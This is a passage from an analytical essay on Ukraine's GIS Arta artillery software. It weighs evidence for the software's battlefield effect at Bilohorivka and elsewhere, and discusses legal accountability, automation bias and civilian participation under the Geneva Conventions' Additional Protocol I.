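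Kindy, who never mentions GIS Arta, blames the Russians for much of the disaster. They chose a textbook bend in the river and staged no decoy crossing elsewhere. They did not bring artillery forward to suppress the Ukrainian guns, and they left the bridge without air defence. The first troops across then stopped on low ground.

Kim reports that Volodymyr, one of GIS Arta's developers, told The Times that the program held information about the crossing and had assigned suitable targets to weapons, but that he could not say the army had used only GIS Arta. The software may have helped most after the first barrage. Kindy names two brigades and the air force among the Ukrainian units involved, and Ukraine's 80th Separate Assault Brigade counted nine attempts to lay a bridge. GIS Arta is meant for this kind of work, sharing out targets among several units while the enemy keeps trying new spots.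 No published record shows which guns received their targets through GIS Arta.

The loss figures range from about 33 to about 100 pieces of equipment. The 80th Brigade claimed at least 73, according to Euromaidan Press's *Russian troops suffer epic fail while attempting to cross river at Bilohorivka* (2022). Amateur analysts counted 73 in drone footage by 12 May and about 85 the next day. An earlier count by Ukraine Weapons Tracker, quoted by The War Zone, listed about 33. Kindy gives 50 to 70, and the regional governor, Serhii Haidai, claimed about 100 in Ukrinform's *Defeat near Bilohorivka*. Krever and Konovalova (2022), in *CNN travels to site of one of Russia's biggest single defeats*, saw a field of burnt-out armour on 17 May, but took their total of 73 from the Ukrainian military. A total between 70 and 85 seems likely, because people could count the wrecks in the pictures.

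The human losses are much less certain:

- Kim's summary of The Times has about 1,500 men lost. Maxim had called a figure of more than 1,500 a rumour.
- Haidai claimed almost 1,000 dead, and Kindy gives a range of 300 to 1,000.
- The volunteer group InformNapalm, citing inside sources, said that Russia sent 550 men and about 65 survived.
- The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 14* gives 485 casualties out of 550 men. That is exactly InformNapalm's 550 minus 65, so it is probably the same claim again.
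- The New York Times estimated well over 400 killed or wounded, according to Ukrinform's *NYT*, which also repeats the 485.
- A Twitter user quoted by The War Zone suggested 200 to 250 casualties, some 50 of them dead, because crews seemed to have abandoned some vehicles before the Ukrainians hit them.

An exact count would show how badly the crossing failed, but not how much of the failure was due to software.

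### What would show that the software mattered

The most useful evidence would be a log of fire missions that records when each target was sighted, reported and assigned, and when the first shot was fired. It would have to include missions that failed because the target left. Comparing brigades with and without GIS Arta would be less useful, since well-run brigades with plenty of drones probably also adopt new software early. A fairer test would compare the share of targets hit, the shells fired per target and the guns lost in the same brigade before and after it got the program, or on days when the network worked and days when it failed. Ukraine has good reasons to keep such data secret in wartime. Without it, it is hard to weigh the larger claims about GIS Arta against other explanations of how Ukraine's artillery performed.

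### Fewer guns and fewer shells

New America says that Russian guns outnumbered Ukrainian ones by 20 to 1 on parts of the front and that GIS Arta helped Ukraine overcome this. The summer of 2022 is a hard test for that claim, because Ukraine had GIS Arta throughout and still lost ground. *Field Artillery in the defensive war of Ukraine 2022-2023* (Świętochowski 2024), a study by a Polish artillery officer and academic, puts the Russian advantage at 10 to 1 in some sectors. Russia fired 20,000 to 30,000 shells a day, while Ukraine's daily use fell from 12,000–15,000 to 5,000–6,000 as its Soviet-type ammunition ran short. Ukrainian infantry suffered heavy losses, and by 3 July Russia had taken Sievierodonetsk and Lysychansk, the cities that the failed crossing had been meant to cut off.

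In Świętochowski's account, the balance improved for Ukraine when Western guns and ammunition arrived, along with American HIMARS launchers, whose guided rockets destroyed Russian ammunition depots. By then neither side had much trouble finding targets, but both lacked the guns and shells to fire at them, and assigning targets faster could not fix that shortage. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that RUSI made a similar point about Ukraine's counteroffensive, calling for proper funding of ammunition production and spare parts.

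Software can still reduce the number of shells gunners need. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that Bronia cuts ammunition use by a factor of 5 to 10. A saving that large across the whole army would have closed most of the gap in shells by itself, so the figure is probably a best case. Drones bring a similar saving. In RUSI's *Ukrainian drones drop grenades on Russian soldiers*, the airpower researcher Justin Bronk explains that a drone crew can watch the first shell land and correct the aim at once, before the guns fire a large salvo.

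Świętochowski gives a large share of the credit to Ukraine's command of its artillery, alongside Western support. GIS Arta may have contributed to that command, but Kropyva, which more units had, and good planning before the invasion may have contributed too.

### Moving before the enemy fires back

New America also credits GIS Arta with letting batteries set up, fire and move on within minutes instead of hours. But assigning targets faster does little to shorten a battery's exposure to enemy radar, which begins with the first shot, after the target has been assigned. The software can help indirectly by letting a crew stay hidden until it has a target, or by splitting a mission among several guns so that each fires fewer rounds.

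Świętochowski writes that Ukrainian batteries generally changed position within 20 minutes. According to RUSI, a Russian targeting cycle takes 3 minutes when the system works and up to 30 otherwise. A battery that takes 20 minutes to move can therefore get away from a slow Russian unit, but it would still be in place long after a good one had completed its targeting cycle.

His description of the fighting around Kyiv in early 2022 also fits badly with Telenko's picture of single guns scattered along the front since 2015. Ukrainian guns mostly stood in ordinary batteries, 20 to 40 metres apart, because they had no navigation equipment and an officer had to see each gun to line it up. Spreading them out required better guns rather than an app. "Western weapons allow us to disperse and have a longer range," the command of the 43rd Artillery Brigade said in an interview that Low (2023) translated.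 The brigade also needed "eyes", as its gunners had phoned civilians to ask where a shell had landed, then looked for the place on Google Maps.

### Better than Western systems?

Asia Times wrote that no Western artillery system was as capable as GIS Arta, but cited no test. New America reported Western envy of the system, but its evidence was a Ukrainian artillery officer's remark that "the Americans are impressed". The claim persists in AOS's *Artillery in the Drone Age* (2026), which cites GIS Arta and Delta as examples of how Ukraine has moved beyond the networks that Western armies spent decades building.

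The evidence for Delta is better. Méheut and Konovalova report that Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta joins every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network, and added, "Ours does not." In a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian drone units using Delta did severe simulated damage to alliance formations. But Driscoll was talking about connecting systems and the exercise was about drones, so neither compared artillery software.

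Telenko wrote that US Army artillery took 5 minutes to fire after a call in the Second World War, 15 in Vietnam and an hour by 2022. He attributed the increase to checks against hitting friendly troops and to military lawyers reviewing each request. In Iraq in 2006, he wrote, a special forces team cut the wait to 15 minutes by using a system that tracked friendly units and contacting a rocket battery directly, bypassing the lawyers.

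## Who answers for a strike that software helped assign

The checks that Telenko blamed for slow American artillery exist because somebody has to decide whether an attack is lawful. Faster software can shorten the wait, but it doesn't remove the need for that decision. How much of the decision people make themselves depends on the kind of system.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The user cannot know in advance exactly what such a weapon will hit, or when. With a decision-support system, a person chooses what to attack and when. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists these systems as a separate concern, partly because people may rely too much on their output.

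Judging by the public evidence, GIS Arta is decision support. A person normally recognises the target and reports it, the program helps choose who fires, and a crew loads and fires the gun. Counter-battery fire comes closest to automated targeting, because radar can find a gun that nobody has seen. If Asia Times is right that GIS Arta sends coordinates to a battery automatically, the crew might be the first people to make any decision about that target, although the gun still would not fire without them.

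Hardly any of the legal debate is about GIS Arta. The ICRC writes about military AI in general, and lawyers who discuss Ukrainian apps have mostly looked at ones for civilians. GIS Arta probably has no machine learning, so the concern about models whose reasoning nobody can follow may not apply to it, but tired people trusting a screen is still a problem.

### What the law requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to it, as the lawyers Michael Schmitt and William Biggerstaff note in a 2022 post for the *Ukraine Symposium*, published online by West Point's Lieber Institute.

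- Distinction (Article 48) means that armies must tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and direct their operations only against military objectives.
- Proportionality (Article 51) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test concerns what the attacker expected beforehand, so a bad outcome doesn't by itself prove a breach. The same article bans attacks aimed at civilians and indiscriminate attacks.
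- Precaution (Article 57) requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the expected harm excessive.

An army truck parked beside a farmhouse is a lawful target, but if a family is in the house, the commander has to weigh their lives against the value of destroying the truck. The attack might be lawful with a guided shell but not with a salvo of unguided ones.

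The choice of gun, which GIS Arta helps make, is therefore partly a legal decision. The program accounts for whether the munition is suitable, but New America's examples cover only its effectiveness against the target, not the harm to people nearby. A commander who accepts the highlighted battery without thinking about the farmhouse has skipped a step that Article 57 requires.

### Three people with part of the picture

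Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In most descriptions of GIS Arta, this person is the commander who approves the mission. But the observer has the best view of the target and may not know which weapon will fire. The commander sees a marker on a map, perhaps with a photograph, and any civilian buildings that someone has marked, while the gun crew receives only the barrel's bearing and elevation.

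All three can act reasonably and still kill the family. After sending the report, the observer might see children go into the house and assume that the commander is watching the same drone video. The commander might assume that the observer would have mentioned any children.

The duty to call off an attack is broader, because the treaty does not limit it to planners. An observer who sees the children has to report them, and a crew that hears about them has to stop. A shared network can help if it carries a cancellation as fast as an order to fire, though nobody can recall an unguided shell already in the air.

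Criminal guilt is harder to establish than a failure of care. Article 85 treats an attack on civilians as a grave breach only when somebody commits it wilfully, which excludes most honest mistakes. Under Article 86, superiors can be responsible for their subordinates' breaches if they knew, or had information from which they should have known, and did not do what they could to prevent them. Article 91 makes each warring party responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, so Ukraine can be responsible for a strike, and may owe compensation if it was a violation, even if no soldier is guilty of a crime.

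The programmers who wrote the rule for ranking the guns did not plan any particular attack, so Article 57 fits them badly. Article 36 separately requires the state to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, argues that these reviews must include AI decision-support systems that form part of the process of using a weapon. Most of the volunteer systems that Bondar counted had no official approval, so GIS Arta may well have reached gunners without any lawyer reviewing it.

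### Whether speed weakens checking

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. The ICRC says this tendency is especially strong under stress, citing experts it consulted with the Geneva Academy, a Swiss law institute. In the worst case, the officer becomes a "human rubber stamp" who approves whatever the software recommends. This worry is plausible for an artillery command post, but an expert consultation is weaker evidence than a test on people assigning real fire missions.

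The main danger with GIS Arta is probably the target marker rather than the guns it highlights, since a bad choice of gun often just wastes time or shells. The marker may look the same whether it came from a pilot who watched a tank a minute ago or from a soldier who heard an engine behind some trees. The ICRC recommends that designers let users see how old the data is and challenge the output, and it warns that an error in one system can spread through others that build on it. A mistaken report could look more certain each time it passes from one map to another, because the person who had doubts is no longer there to explain them.

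A simple calculation shows how speed and weaker checking combine. If units handle *N* reports a day, a share *e* of them is wrong, and the commander catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, the number of mistaken strikes is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

In a hypothetical batch of 100 reports, 4 are wrong. A commander who catches 3 of the 4 allows one mistaken strike. If haste means the commander catches only 1 of the 4, three mistaken strikes result. If the faster process also doubles the number of reports handled, the total rises to six. The doubling is the least certain assumption for Ukraine, since its gunners have often had too few shells for the targets they already knew about.

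The ICRC proposes "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. Units could still benefit from GIS Arta by using the minutes it saves in finding a free battery to take a second look at the drone video. But a quick tap on a screen removes the chance to object that several officers had under the old, slower route up through several headquarters.

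Some campaigners at Article 36, a group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, want to go further. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for recommending targets until international rules exist. This would probably not cover GIS Arta, which recommends guns for targets that somebody has already reported.

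During the 2026 war in Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in a campaign where Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Information about a building can be years out of date when somebody attacks it. GIS Arta, by contrast, mostly handles reports that are minutes old, so its typical error would be assigning a strike on a vehicle that has left, although a farmhouse nobody has marked poses the same kind of problem as the Minab school.

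### What speaks for the software

An observer who confirmed a target two minutes ago knows more about who is near it than one who confirmed it twenty minutes ago. If GIS Arta shortens the time between the last observation and the first shell, it makes the check that Article 57 requires more useful, provided that somebody does it.

Better aim also helps civilians, because fewer shells land away from the target. The ICRC accepts this argument in general, writing that careful use of decision-support tools can improve compliance with the law, for instance by helping commanders choose weapons that cause less incidental harm. It also suggests designing tools to track civilians and alert troops when civilians are present. GIS Arta's map markings for civilian objects are a modest version of this. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) argues that protecting civilian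 infrastructure depends less on how well such tools perform than on legal discipline, transparency and human judgment in their use.

The software could also help investigators after a strike. If an officer gives an order by voice over the radio, they may have only people's memories to go on. A program that already handles the coordinates, users and times could keep a record of them. To be of much use, the log would also have to include the observer's picture, the civilian objects marked on the map at the time, the guns the program highlighted, and the name of whoever approved the mission. Such a log could clear or incriminate a commander, but it would not show whether the commander had studied the picture before approving the mission.

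In the fullest public description of GIS Arta, New America does not say whether the software keeps a log of past missions, for how long, or who may read it. Ukraine would have good reasons to keep such a log secret during the war, since Russia could use it to learn where the guns had been and how the army uses them. The encryption that protects the messages from Russia could also prevent a prosecutor from reading them, unless the army hands over the keys.

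New America's article does not mention any inquiry into a strike assigned through GIS Arta. This is weak evidence that there has been none, because the article is about how the software helps Ukraine fight. Outsiders also might not know that an inquiry involved GIS Arta, since no public record identifies the strikes it assigned. The ICRC recommends that after using decision-support systems, armies review how they performed, including any effect on civilians, and suspend those with serious faults until they are fixed and retested. Ukrainian units may do something like this internally.

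### Programmers, phones and satellites

Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless and for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. GIS Arta's developers may have been civilians, at least at first. The ICRC treats technology companies and their employees as civilian by default, but both can lose protection. A server becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. Russia could therefore have a legal case for attacking a server that passes on fire missions, even if the person who programmed it remains protected.

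Whether the programmer remains protected depends on how closely the work is tied to a particular attack. The Lieber Institute explains the ICRC's three conditions for direct participation in hostilities, which Schmitt and Biggerstaff accept. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or protected people and objects. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of a specific operation that does, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. Writing a map program in an office in Kyiv probably fails the causation test, because it builds a general ability to fight. Keeping the network running during a battle so that a particular mission gets through might pass it. Even more obvious cases are disputed. The ICRC does not count building and storing a homemade bomb in a workshop as direct participation, but Schmitt and Biggerstaff do. A developer who has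 joined the army is a combatant and does not have a civilian's protection.

No account describes civilians reporting targets directly into GIS Arta. The observers with phones in New America's article belong to the army. Civilians have used e-Enemy, a government chatbot for reporting Russian troops. Small Wars Journal writes that the information goes to Delta after validation, and that a citizen's message can begin a process that ends with an artillery or drone strike. Another app, ePPO, lets people report a missile or drone to air defence units by pointing a phone at it and pressing a button.

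Schmitt and Biggerstaff conclude that people who use ePPO are sometimes taking a direct part in hostilities. In the app's first reported success, air defences engaged a cruise missile a few seconds after the data arrived, which makes the causal link very short. DeGroote (2025), in *Learning Lessons From Ukraine*, argues that reports through such apps count as direct participation only in exceptional circumstances. The disagreement matters less for e-Enemy, because photographs must first be validated and the troops in them may have gone by then. The clearest case for artillery involved no app. Gunners of the 43rd Brigade phoned civilians to ask where a shell had landed, which is a spotter's job. A civilian who understood the purpose of the call would probably have met all three conditions.

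Lawyers also dispute how long the loss of protection lasts. The ICRC thinks a villager who reports a column regains protection once the report is finished. Schmitt and Biggerstaff think someone who reports repeatedly stays a lawful target until they clearly stop. They add that reporting does not itself violate international law.

A soldier at a checkpoint cannot see whether a villager is reporting a convoy or texting a sister, so suspicion endangers people who have never reported anything. DeGroote recalls that in the first war crimes trial in Ukraine, a Russian soldier was convicted of shooting a civilian he suspected of reporting his position by phone. *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour* (2023), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, quotes a soldier who said his unit had permission to shoot anyone with a phone, though Russian authorities may have planted the story.

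DeGroote therefore puts part of the burden on the state. Ukraine should warn users of the danger, which e-Enemy did not do. It should also separate military tools from civilian ones as far as feasible, but e-Enemy is part of Diia, the app in which Ukrainians pay taxes and renew passports. An attack on e-Enemy could also take down those services. GIS Arta is a separate program, so this objection does not apply to it.

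GIS Arta shares networks with civilians, including Starlink. DeGroote considers such sharing lawful for civilian reporting apps because nobody can yet fully separate military and civilian traffic, and the same reasoning applies to GIS Arta. But the parts of a private satellite network that carry fire missions can become military objectives, with consequences for everyone else who uses them. SpaceX does not approve targets, and the army remains responsible for the precautions in Article 57 when the link fails. An order to cancel may have to travel over the same connection as the order to fire, so a failure could keep it from reaching the crew. An army could address this by requiring crews to get confirmation before firing on a mission more than a few minutes old.

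### Ukrainian and UN rules

Ukraine had no special rules for military AI when Bondar wrote in November 2024. The Ministry of Digital Transformation offered businesses voluntary guidelines and indicated that it did not plan to regulate AI in defence. Bondar counts this lack of regulation among the reasons Ukrainian developers could move quickly. It is unclear whether the policy had changed by late 2026. The 2025 order on Delta is about which system military units should use. A rule limited to AI might not cover GIS Arta, but Additional Protocol I applies to an attack whatever software the commander used.

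Governments at the United Nations have concentrated on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It did not commit to binding rules, which about 100 countries wanted but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so any country can block a deal.

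The drafters can start from a text that a group of government experts adopted on 4 September. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. GIS Arta, as publicly described, does not meet this definition, because a crew has to fire the gun and a person has usually identified the target.

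The wording could still cover software like GIS Arta. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The looser phrase might include a changing network of sensors and programs, any of which could send data to a weapon at some point. The text also considers what the combination is capable of doing. If Ukraine connected a target-assignment program to software that recognises vehicles and to a howitzer that can fire by remote control, the whole network might qualify even if officers always approved each shot. The program might then need a legal review as part of a weapon.

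The experts' text also contains requirements that would help investigators. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written shortly before the text was adopted, praises the draft's provisions on human judgement and control and on making a system's functioning traceable and explainable. These provisions concern autonomous weapons. If the final rules keep that scope, an army would have to be able to trace how an autonomous weapon chose its target, but could still decide whether to record who approved a GIS Arta mission.
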